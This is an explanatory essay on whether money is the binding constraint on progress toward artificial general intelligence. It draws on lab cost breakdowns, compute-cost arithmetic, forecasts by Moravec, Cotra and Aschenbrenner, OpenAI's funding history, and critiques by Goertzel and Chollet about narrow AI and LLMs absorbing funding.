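# Whether money limits progress toward artificial general intelligence, and how narrow AI feeds into it

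## What it means for money to limit progress, and what an AI budget buys

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they aim to build it, and they and their rivals spend far more on it than they did a few years ago. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI systems, reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Whether even more money would bring AGI sooner depends on what a company lacks. It can run short of cash, but also of electricity, ideas, or chips that nobody has for sale, and money helps more with some of these shortages than others.

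### What counts as general

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), compare a system with a well-educated adult across ten mental faculties, such as reasoning and memory, and score each one. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit.

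The choice of definition affects whether money appears to limit progress. A system could meet the charter's standard one occupation at a time, so paying to train it for law, then accounting, then radiology would count as progress. On the ten-faculty test, the same spending achieves little while one faculty is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. If no known method supplies that ability, a larger budget helps only by funding the search for one. Under the profit test, cheaper chips could bring AGI closer without any system becoming more capable. From here on, AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. This definition excludes physical labour and doesn't depend on profit.

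Narrow AI is AI that a company builds or sells for one kind of task, such as ranking adverts, playing Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. It was once easy to distinguish from general AI, since a Go program could not write a letter, but general-purpose models, which learn from a very wide range of text, code and images, have blurred the distinction. According to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, the software company Cursor's model for programmers, Composer 2.5, is an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Narrow systems can also share a design with general ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the system that picks posts for an Instagram feed is a large transformer, the same design of neural network that underlies chatbots. Much AI spending could therefore be counted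 as either narrow or general.

### Binding constraints, with numbers

A binding constraint is the input that would speed progress now if there were more of it, while more of the other inputs would do little. Economists would say it has the highest marginal effect, meaning that a small addition of it produces the most extra progress.

Take an imaginary lab where each researcher needs 200 chips to do useful work. A researcher costs $1 million a year and a chip rents for $20,000 a year, so one equipped researcher costs $5 million. The lab has 1,000 researchers and 200,000 chips, and its yearly bill is $5 billion. With R for researchers and C for chips, its speed is:

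progress = min(R, C/200)

The scarcer input sets the pace. Suppose the lab gets another $1 billion a year. If chip owners have plenty to rent, the lab adds 200 researchers and 40,000 chips and speeds up by 20%. Money was the binding constraint, because everything the lab needed was for sale. If instead every chip is in use and no owner will give one up, chips are the binding constraint. The billion would pay for 1,000 more researchers, but progress would not change because they would have nothing to run experiments on.

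Between these two extremes, owners will sell chips at a higher price. If each additional chip costs the lab $40,000, then an equipped researcher costs $9 million. The $1 billion pays for 111 of these researchers, and the lab speeds up by 11% instead of 20%.

The market of 2026 looks most like this middle case. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, at "significantly more" than it pays under multi-year ones, according to the share-sale prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic could still buy more computing power, but each dollar bought less. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% that year. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry could not buy enough computing power to meet demand,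 even though the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year.

The fixed ratio of 200 chips per researcher is too rigid, because researchers who are short of chips can look for methods that need fewer. Chips can also substitute for researchers by running AI agents that do research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) lists "automated or human labor" as an input to AI development, alongside computing power for training and for experiments. The more research AI agents do, the more a lab's supply of labour depends on its chips, so a chip shortage then limits labour as well as training and experiments.

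### One company or the whole field, and over what period

In the middle case above, the lab outbid another buyer for about 22,000 chips. If that buyer was a rival lab with the same recipe, 111 of the rival's researchers now sit idle, the field as a whole has gained nothing, and the extra money has gone to the owners of the chips. If the new price also applies to the winning lab's existing 200,000 chips when their leases are renewed, its yearly bill rises by $4 billion, four times the sum it received.

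So more money can speed up one company without speeding up the field as much. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Anthropic gained a lot of capacity, but those chips were already running, so the field gained only to the extent that Anthropic used them better than xAI would have.

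When the supply of chips is fixed, whether a lab's purchases speed up research on general AI depends on who would otherwise have used the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably had less than half. Much of the rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and recommender systems, the programs that choose adverts and posts. Research on general AI as a whole gains nothing when one lab takes chips from another, but it gains at the expense of narrow AI when the chips come from an advert-ranking system.

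That second source of growth will run out. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's total, however much cash they have.

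Whether money is the limit also depends on the period. Over a few months the stock of chips is nearly fixed, and extra money mostly raises the price. Over several years high prices pay for new chip factories, power stations and data centres, and the shortage can ease. Labs already buy on that longer horizon. By Sacra's account of the prospectus, about half of the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to suppliers falls due in 2031 or later. But money can also become the limit again over those years, so a lab that is short of chips in 2026 could be short of capital in 2030. Epoch AI expected the industry's yearly investment in chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading labs can no longer grow by taking chips from others, continued fourfold growth would require that investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks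 this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### What a frontier lab spends its money on

A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the best available. Its largest cost is computing power, or compute. The final training run uses compute to produce the model that the company releases. Before that run, the lab also uses compute for experiments, which include small trial runs, tests of new methods, and models that are never released. After release, it needs compute for inference, which means running the model each time somebody uses it. The lab also pays for researchers and other staff, and for data, which it licenses from publishers, commissions from experts or generates with its own models.

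The most recent accounts for a lab of this kind are Anthropic's. The prospectus figures that Sacra reports for the first nine months of 2026 imply operating costs of about $34.5 billion, of which $18.8 billion, or 55%, went to compute and infrastructure. The rest includes staff, whom Anthropic pays partly in shares, and about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the compute bill for the first half of the year. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Customers pay for the computing power they use, but research computing has to be funded from profits or by investors, so it is the part of the budget most exposed to a shortage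 of money.

Epoch AI assembled more detailed breakdowns for 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and Hong Kong share-listing documents for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Share of operating costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
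| Staff | 30% (includes other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is rough, and its total is probably too low. According to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), the company later disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025. With revenue of about $4.6 billion, that implies costs above $12.6 billion. None of the three breakdowns lists data separately. Some of its cost is counted as compute, since a lab that generates its own training text does so on its own chips.

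The final training run is a small part of what an AI company spends on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of training each company's released models and divided it by the company's total spending on research compute. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, when the total was about $5 billion, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the calculations performed, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a well-planned final run does. But most of the research compute spending at all three companies went toward finding out what works.

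A company behind the frontier can skip some of the search by learning from published papers or rumour, or by training on a leading model's answers. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. If this explanation is right, the cost of reaching a given level of ability for the first time is a poor guide to what the next company must pay.

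### From dollars to capability

Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or floating point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. Denain and Wu convert FLOP into money as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that the US government's 2025 framework for controlling AI exports set a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training. An Nvidia H800 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If it achieves a quarter of that and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, the research compute behind such a run would cost about $2.3 billion.

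What the company gets for this depends first on scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's error falls as its compute, data and size grow together. The error usually measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by 10%. If a $20 million run leaves an error of 3.0, a $200 million run would leave an error of 2.7, and a $2 billion run 2.43. Investors can plan around the improvement because it is predictable, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before. The law also does not predict what a model with an error of 2.43 can do that the previous model could not.

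Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, lowers the price of each step. If a new training method halves the compute that a model needs, the $200 million run costs $100 million, or the lab can spend the full $200 million and get a result that would have cost $400 million under the old method. Researchers multiply the amount of compute by the efficiency of the methods to get effective compute, so a lab with three times the chips and methods twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. Estimates of how fast methods improve are somewhat disputed. Finding better methods also costs money, because labs find them largely by experiment, and experiments take up much of the research budget.

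## The view that general AI is bought with computing power, and so with money

If capability keeps rising with compute all the way to AGI, then AGI will arrive when somebody can pay for enough compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Stanford students in 2024 that he didn't care whether the company burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, provided it could pay its bills (Fortune, 2024). According to Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long*, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, thinks the better question is now "how much until AGI?", because anyone who could afford enough compute could build it today.

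On this view, a model's capability rises predictably with compute, and compute costs money. Each generation of models needs several times as much compute as the last, and chips don't get cheaper fast enough to offset the increase. So the date of AGI depends on how fast AI budgets grow.

Altman stated the first premise in early 2025, saying that a developer can spend "arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). His claim goes beyond the scaling laws, which predict only a model's error.

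Some of the evidence for rising costs came from OpenAI's own researchers. VentureBeat reported their estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling every 3.5 months. Growth that large takes a little over five years at that pace, and Moore's law, the rule that computing power doubles about every two years, would have increased compute only about sixfold in that time. Developers got the rest by running many more chips for longer and by switching to chips better suited to neural networks. If the trend had continued while chip prices halved every two years, a $1 million run would have become a $1 billion run in about three and a half years.

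The argument has a gap, because a developer could have unlimited compute and still not know what program to run on it. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its research director at the time, addressed this in a July 2017 email to his co-founders Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, which OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued the company. Sutskever accepted that several key ideas were missing, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, but he expected researchers to find them once they had fast enough computers. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because people lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model if experiments are shorter. Hardware therefore determined which ideas anyone could test, so if he was right, money also buys ideas indirectly.

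Less than a year and a half earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produced them, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips in a single experiment. Before that, a large cluster mostly let a lab run many small experiments at once. Sutskever considered this a minor advantage, and a university could compete with Google. Afterwards, a lab with more chips could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time.

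His estimate of the price was much too low. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI and that, with the right algorithm, an overnight experiment might produce it as soon as four years later. By 2026 Anthropic alone was spending about that much on computing in one quarter.

### Moravec's history of cheap machines

The argument is older than scaling laws. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI improves as quickly as its researchers get faster machines. By his count, general computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the machines that AI researchers used stayed near 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). As computing got cheaper, the researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

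| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

So the money behind each machine fell more than a thousandfold. Early programs for reasoning and translation had disappointed their sponsors, and US military support shrank with the end of the Vietnam War. When funding recovered in the early 1980s, more research groups shared it. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been powerful enough, so a shortage of money explains only part of the freeze.

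Moravec compared this with chess. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and the programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec rated Deep Blue's special-purpose chips as equal to a 3-million-MIPS computer. The comparison only partly supports him, because chess programs also needed good ideas, as he acknowledged, and Deep Blue was an extremely narrow system.

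Moravec estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by starting from the retina, which makes about a million edge or motion detections ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. The biggest supercomputers would soon be that fast, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought human-level AI would have to wait until that much computing power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

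Moravec's forecast, then, relies on falling computer prices, and budgets hardly need to grow. He was roughly right about the hardware. His 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and an Nvidia H800 chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. But he greatly underestimated training. He imagined that the computers that taught robots might be 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 years at 100 million MIPS. He also misjudged what people would pay, even though he had noticed the likely reason, which is that a company can train a system once and then copy it for every customer.

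### Willingness to spend as a forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the budget into an explicit variable. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take, using biological comparisons that ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation in all of evolution. She then let better methods reduce that requirement over time, and compared it with what the largest budget could buy:

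affordable FLOP = willingness to spend on one training run × FLOP per dollar

Her median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. Readers who put their own values into the model have reached medians as early as 2030, so the estimate depends heavily on the inputs.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. The cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, which on her assumptions happens in the early 2040s. After that, budgets could grow only as fast as the economy. She also assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years.

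Spending is only one source of growth in this model. Over ten years it rises 32-fold, while cheaper chips add a factor of 16. If better methods halve the computing power required every two years, they add another factor of 32. The total is 14 doublings, five of them from larger budgets. If spending stayed at $1 billion, the same 14 doublings would take more than fifteen years instead of ten, so a flat budget delays AI but doesn't stop it, even in a model that gives money a central place.

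On Cotra's path, a training run would cost about $1.4 billion by 2026. Anthropic's spending suggests that the largest runs may have cost close to that, and possibly less. The company spent roughly $6 billion on research compute in the first half of 2026. If a tenth of that went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, its final runs in those six months together cost around $600 million.

Total spending, however, was years ahead of her projection. On her assumptions, a single training run would not cost as much as Anthropic's nine-month compute bill of $18.8 billion until about 2033. The extra money went mainly into experiments and serving customers, which her variable leaves out. If Sutskever was right that experiments produce the missing ideas, omitting them makes her model understate how much the money has bought.

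Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to grow about tenfold every two years, with its cost rising from billions of dollars in 2024 to tens of billions in 2026 and more than $1 trillion by about 2030. Cotra's path reaches only about $6 billion in that year, but her figure is for a single training run, and a lab can use one cluster for many runs. Even so, a run that used up a tenth of the cluster's working life would cost $100 billion. Epoch AI expected the whole industry to invest about $1 trillion in chips and data centres during 2026, so Aschenbrenner's forecast requires one project to spend that much within a few years.

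### OpenAI runs out of charity, 2015–2019

OpenAI's early history is the main example used to support this view. Its founders set up a charity to build AGI, decided that donations could not pay for it, and changed the organisation's legal form to raise more money.

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015, Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so that they would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not, according to the emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. But OpenAI (2024) said in a March post that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Musk later testified that he gave $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai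 Inc* list contributions of about $133 million from 2016 to 2021, or 13% of the $1 billion pledge.

Staff pay made up 59% of the charity's expenses in 2016 but only 26% in 2018, although the payroll had doubled. Spending on everything else, including computing, grew from less than $5 million to about $38 million. Some compute also came at a discount. In September 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million worth for $10 million.

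In early 2017 OpenAI's founders tried to calculate how much compute AGI might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. Their project to play the video game Dota 2 had already needed far more compute than they expected.

Yet OpenAI's founders foresaw a shortage of money and acted before it held the lab back. In the July 2017 email, Sutskever asked to expand from 600 chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and about half that to run for a year. He described the lab as "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas". In private notes that November, reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and added that for now more money would not make it faster. The charity spent $51.5 million in 2018.

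In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google without immediate and dramatic action. They had considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency, but he rejected the idea. He proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company, but the others did not want to. He left the board in February. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

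Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Both could be right, because a lab that can pay for its own plans can still fall behind a richer rival. But helping one lab catch up doesn't necessarily speed up the field.

In March 2019 OpenAI, then a charity, set up a company, OpenAI LP, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the charity. OpenAI (2019) said it needed to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, talented staff and supercomputers. Earlier, in its application for charitable status, OpenAI had told the tax authorities that it did not intend to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, as ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reported. In July 2019 Microsoft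 invested $1 billion, according to an announcement by OpenAI (2019), more than seven times what the charity received from donors in six years.

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish while it was defending itself in court. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's mission and enriching themselves. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The two sides had agreed at the time on how much money was needed, though, since Musk himself demanded "billions per year" in an email. Their agreement is good evidence that the founders believed this, but much weaker evidence that AGI actually costs that much.

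### What a charity could have paid for

OpenAI's charity could probably have afforded the training run itself for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. The run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP on Nvidia V100 chips, which can perform at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At a quarter of that speed and $1.50 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $4 million, less than a tenth of what the charity spent in 2018.

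The research behind GPT-3 is harder to fit into a charity's budget. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio held for GPT-3, the research compute cost around $40 million, and the lab had other projects to pay for. Donations fell to $2.7 million in 2020, but donors had less reason to give once investors were paying, so we can't infer from this figure how much a charity could have raised.

The case is much clearer for later models. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost nearly 40 times what the charity had received in six years. A lab funded only by donations on that scale could not have stayed at the frontier. It might still have reached the same capabilities later, as methods improved and chips got cheaper.

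Critics mostly accept that compute is expensive but dispute that enough of it produces general intelligence. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls McCarthy's joking estimate that this would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Computers then ran at about 1 MIPS, and it is hard to believe that this was enough, because nearly all progress since has been made on far more powerful machines.

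But even if McCarthy was wrong about the computers, he could have been right that breakthroughs were missing. Sutskever's answer, that researchers find the ideas once they have the hardware, fits the decade after 2012 well. But it is an extrapolation from past successes, and it would not hold for an idea that large experiments do not help anyone find. A company with tens of billions of dollars could hire researchers in every relevant field to look for such an idea, though nobody can predict how much faster a larger team would find it.

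Another objection is to the assumption that money can buy enough compute. Yampolskiy conceded that his purchase would take all the compute in the world, Windows Central reported. A buyer who tried would drive up the price long before owning all of it. He also named no sum, so no amount of spending could prove his claim wrong. Cotra and Aschenbrenner gave figures and dates, so their forecasts are easier to test.

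## The view that narrow AI gets the money general AI needs

Some people who set out to build AGI long before it was fashionable agree that money held them back. They think investors fund narrow products, or one popular method, and leave almost nothing for other routes to general intelligence. Their complaint is about what individual projects receive and how the field divides its money, not about total spending on AI, so it could be true even in a year of record spending.

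### Goertzel's $25 million

Ben Goertzel, who leads the open-source AGI project OpenCog, has long made this complaint. In 2020 he still saw lack of funding and inadequate computing infrastructure as the main obstacles, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020).

About ten years earlier, he had said how much money he would need for OpenCog's programmers to build his CogPrime design, which would store knowledge as a network of linked items. Some items would stand for familiar concepts, and the system would form others itself. The first goal was an artificial toddler, a robot or virtual character that could respond sensibly when somebody asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. Researchers would then teach it, study it and extend it towards adult abilities.

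Goertzel thought the project needed 33 people, including about ten AI programmers. At $130,000 each per year, they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. Five years of work would cost $25 million, or $10 million to $13 million in a cheaper country. He expected an AI with a toddler's abilities in five years, but thought it could take anywhere from three to eight.

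At the time, OpenCog had nearly secured enough money to pay a handful of people for two years. Some graduate students at Xiamen University in China were also using the software, and Goertzel's company Novamente paid for small improvements through its commercial projects. His teams had written perhaps 40% of the design, but they had mostly chosen the parts that Novamente's projects could use rather than those that mattered most for AGI.

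The sum Goertzel wanted is small by current standards. Anthropic spent that much on computing in less than six hours, on average, in the third quarter of 2026. But a low price is not evidence that the plan would have worked. Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, had 45 people doing AGI research between 1998 and 2001, a larger team than he later asked for, and they did not build an AI with a toddler's abilities. Their computers were much slower, and he said the work had taught him a lot, including what not to do. Still, an investor could reasonably have wanted more evidence before funding a second attempt by the same designer.

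Several wealthy people had told Goertzel that they respected the project but weren't confident it would succeed, and he expected any university expert they consulted to say that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as the Soviet Union's first satellite, but that he couldn't build one without the money.

### Why a general project becomes a narrow one

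A venture capital fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years. Suppose such a fund can back one of two start-ups. The first has a 5% chance of building a general system worth $10 billion in 20 years, and the second has a 30% chance of building a warehouse robot worth $500 million in six. The average payoff is $500 million for the general system and $150 million for the robot. But if the fund needs a return of 20% a year, the general system is worth only about $13 million to it today, and the robot about $50 million. The fund would also have closed about ten years before the general system was finished.

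The same pressure continues after a start-up raises its first money. Its cash lasts two or three years, not long enough to finish the research, so it must persuade new investors with something they can check. Paying customers are the most convincing evidence, and customers want one job done reliably. The company moves its engineers to that job and hires more people with the skills for it. The next investors value the company by its sales, and it can become a narrow AI business without anyone deciding to give up on AGI.

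One weakness of this argument is that investors don't have to wait for AGI itself, because they can sell their shares once the company looks more valuable. They need to see progress every few years, and a general project that can show it, or sell early versions of its system, can keep raising money. So the incentive works against research that produces no visible results until it is nearly complete. CogPrime was research of this kind, since Goertzel did not expect a mind that was 40% built to have 40% of its abilities.

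### Vicarious, from brain theory to robot rental

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George started Vicarious in 2010. George had studied hierarchical models of the brain at Stanford, and Vicarious' *Attempting to Code the Human Brain* (2020) describes their plan to begin with the senses, especially vision, because of its role in early childhood. The company raised ten times what Goertzel had asked for. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* reports a total of $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung.

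Vicarious raised $50 million in one of its later rounds, with money from the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. By then it was a "robotics-focused" start-up (Vicarious, *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty*, 2020). It eventually marketed itself to manufacturers as an installer of robots for tasks too varied for ordinary automation. Intrinsic, an Alphabet robotics company that later became part of Google, bought the business in 2022. Intrinsic praised it as a leader in "Robots as a Service" and took on Phoenix and most of the team, while George and a smaller group joined DeepMind. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, called the deal "slightly strange" for a lab that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence.

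The incentive argument predicts this path, and Vicarious took it even though it was one of only three corporate AGI projects in 2020 that explicitly rejected profit as a goal. But the history would look the same if the company's theory of the brain had not led to general intelligence and it had sold the part that worked. Robotics was also a natural next step for people who thought intelligence starts with the senses. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the general research was still improving when the company moved its staff to robotics, and we can't learn that from the sale.

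### Should governments pay instead?

If private investors can't wait long enough for a return, perhaps governments should fund the research. The usual argument for public funding is that basic research benefits everyone, but the funder can charge for only a small part of the benefit. Governments also don't need to sell their stake after ten years, and they already pay for telescopes and particle accelerators that will never earn a profit.

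Governments had shown little interest in AGI by 2020, according to two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. The researchers searched papers, websites, a database of start-ups and a site where programmers share code, then sorted each project by its institution, size and other features. They counted a project as active if it had published an update in the previous three years. In 2020 they also found 25 projects that the first survey had missed, so most of the apparent growth came from better searching.

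| | 2017, first count | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| **Institution** (some projects have two) | | | |
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **Approximate full-time staff** | | | |
| Up to 5 | 13 | 28 | 30 |
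| 5 to 15 | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Interest in AI grew quickly between 2017 and 2020, but the number of AGI projects hardly changed. About three-quarters of them had about 15 people or fewer. University projects declined, mostly because their leaders retired or moved to other AI work. Fitzgerald and colleagues also looked for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Amazon and Apple, and found none. These findings fit Goertzel's complaint, but the surveys estimated staff numbers and did not compare budgets.

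But the surveys left out most work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, because there was too much of it to examine project by project. They made an exception for projects that explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. The 2020 survey classed Google Brain as mainly narrow AI, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer. So the surveys show that people who called their work AGI had small teams, but much of the research that led to general systems wasn't called AGI. Another 39 projects claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, and the survey suggests that some may have used the term to attract attention.

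Governments funded two of the four projects with at least 50 staff, the Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project. The other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. Both brain projects were based in Lausanne, Switzerland, and used computers to model the brain. Their government funding was meant mainly to advance medicine, though the European Commission also hoped that brain simulation could revive Europe's economy. Neither project produced a general AI system, but they are a poor test of public funding for AGI because their funders were not paying for that. They do suggest that governments also want a specific practical benefit. Governments can also be impatient, as the US military's early cuts to AI funding showed.

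The case for public funding would be weaker if long-term research on AGI also earned money in the short term, which Fitzgerald and colleagues call "AGI profit-R&D synergy". In 2020 they found only hints of it. Since then Anthropic has earned billions of dollars from general-purpose models, so a company no longer has to choose a narrow product to attract investors.

### Chollet's version of the complaint

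Once general-purpose models had become the best-funded part of AI, the complaint shifted to large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text. François Chollet, a researcher known for the Keras programming library, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He said it had led other labs to stop publishing their best research, and that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". In 2015, he said, perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

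Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he isn't impressed by a model that can do many things because it has seen many examples. His test of this efficiency, ARC-AGI, consists of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must work out and apply. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, offered more than $1 million in prizes, including $500,000 for the first team to solve 85% of the puzzles. They said they wanted to redirect research towards other designs, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*.

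Chollet was right that LLMs attracted most of the new money and people, but his prediction that existing methods had reached a plateau has proved less accurate. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85% on a harder second version of the test. The best scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The prize was intended to draw researchers away from LLMs, but it also led to better ways to use them. One highly ranked system, which Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, runs on an open LLM from the Qwen family and scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using four modest chips for twelve hours.

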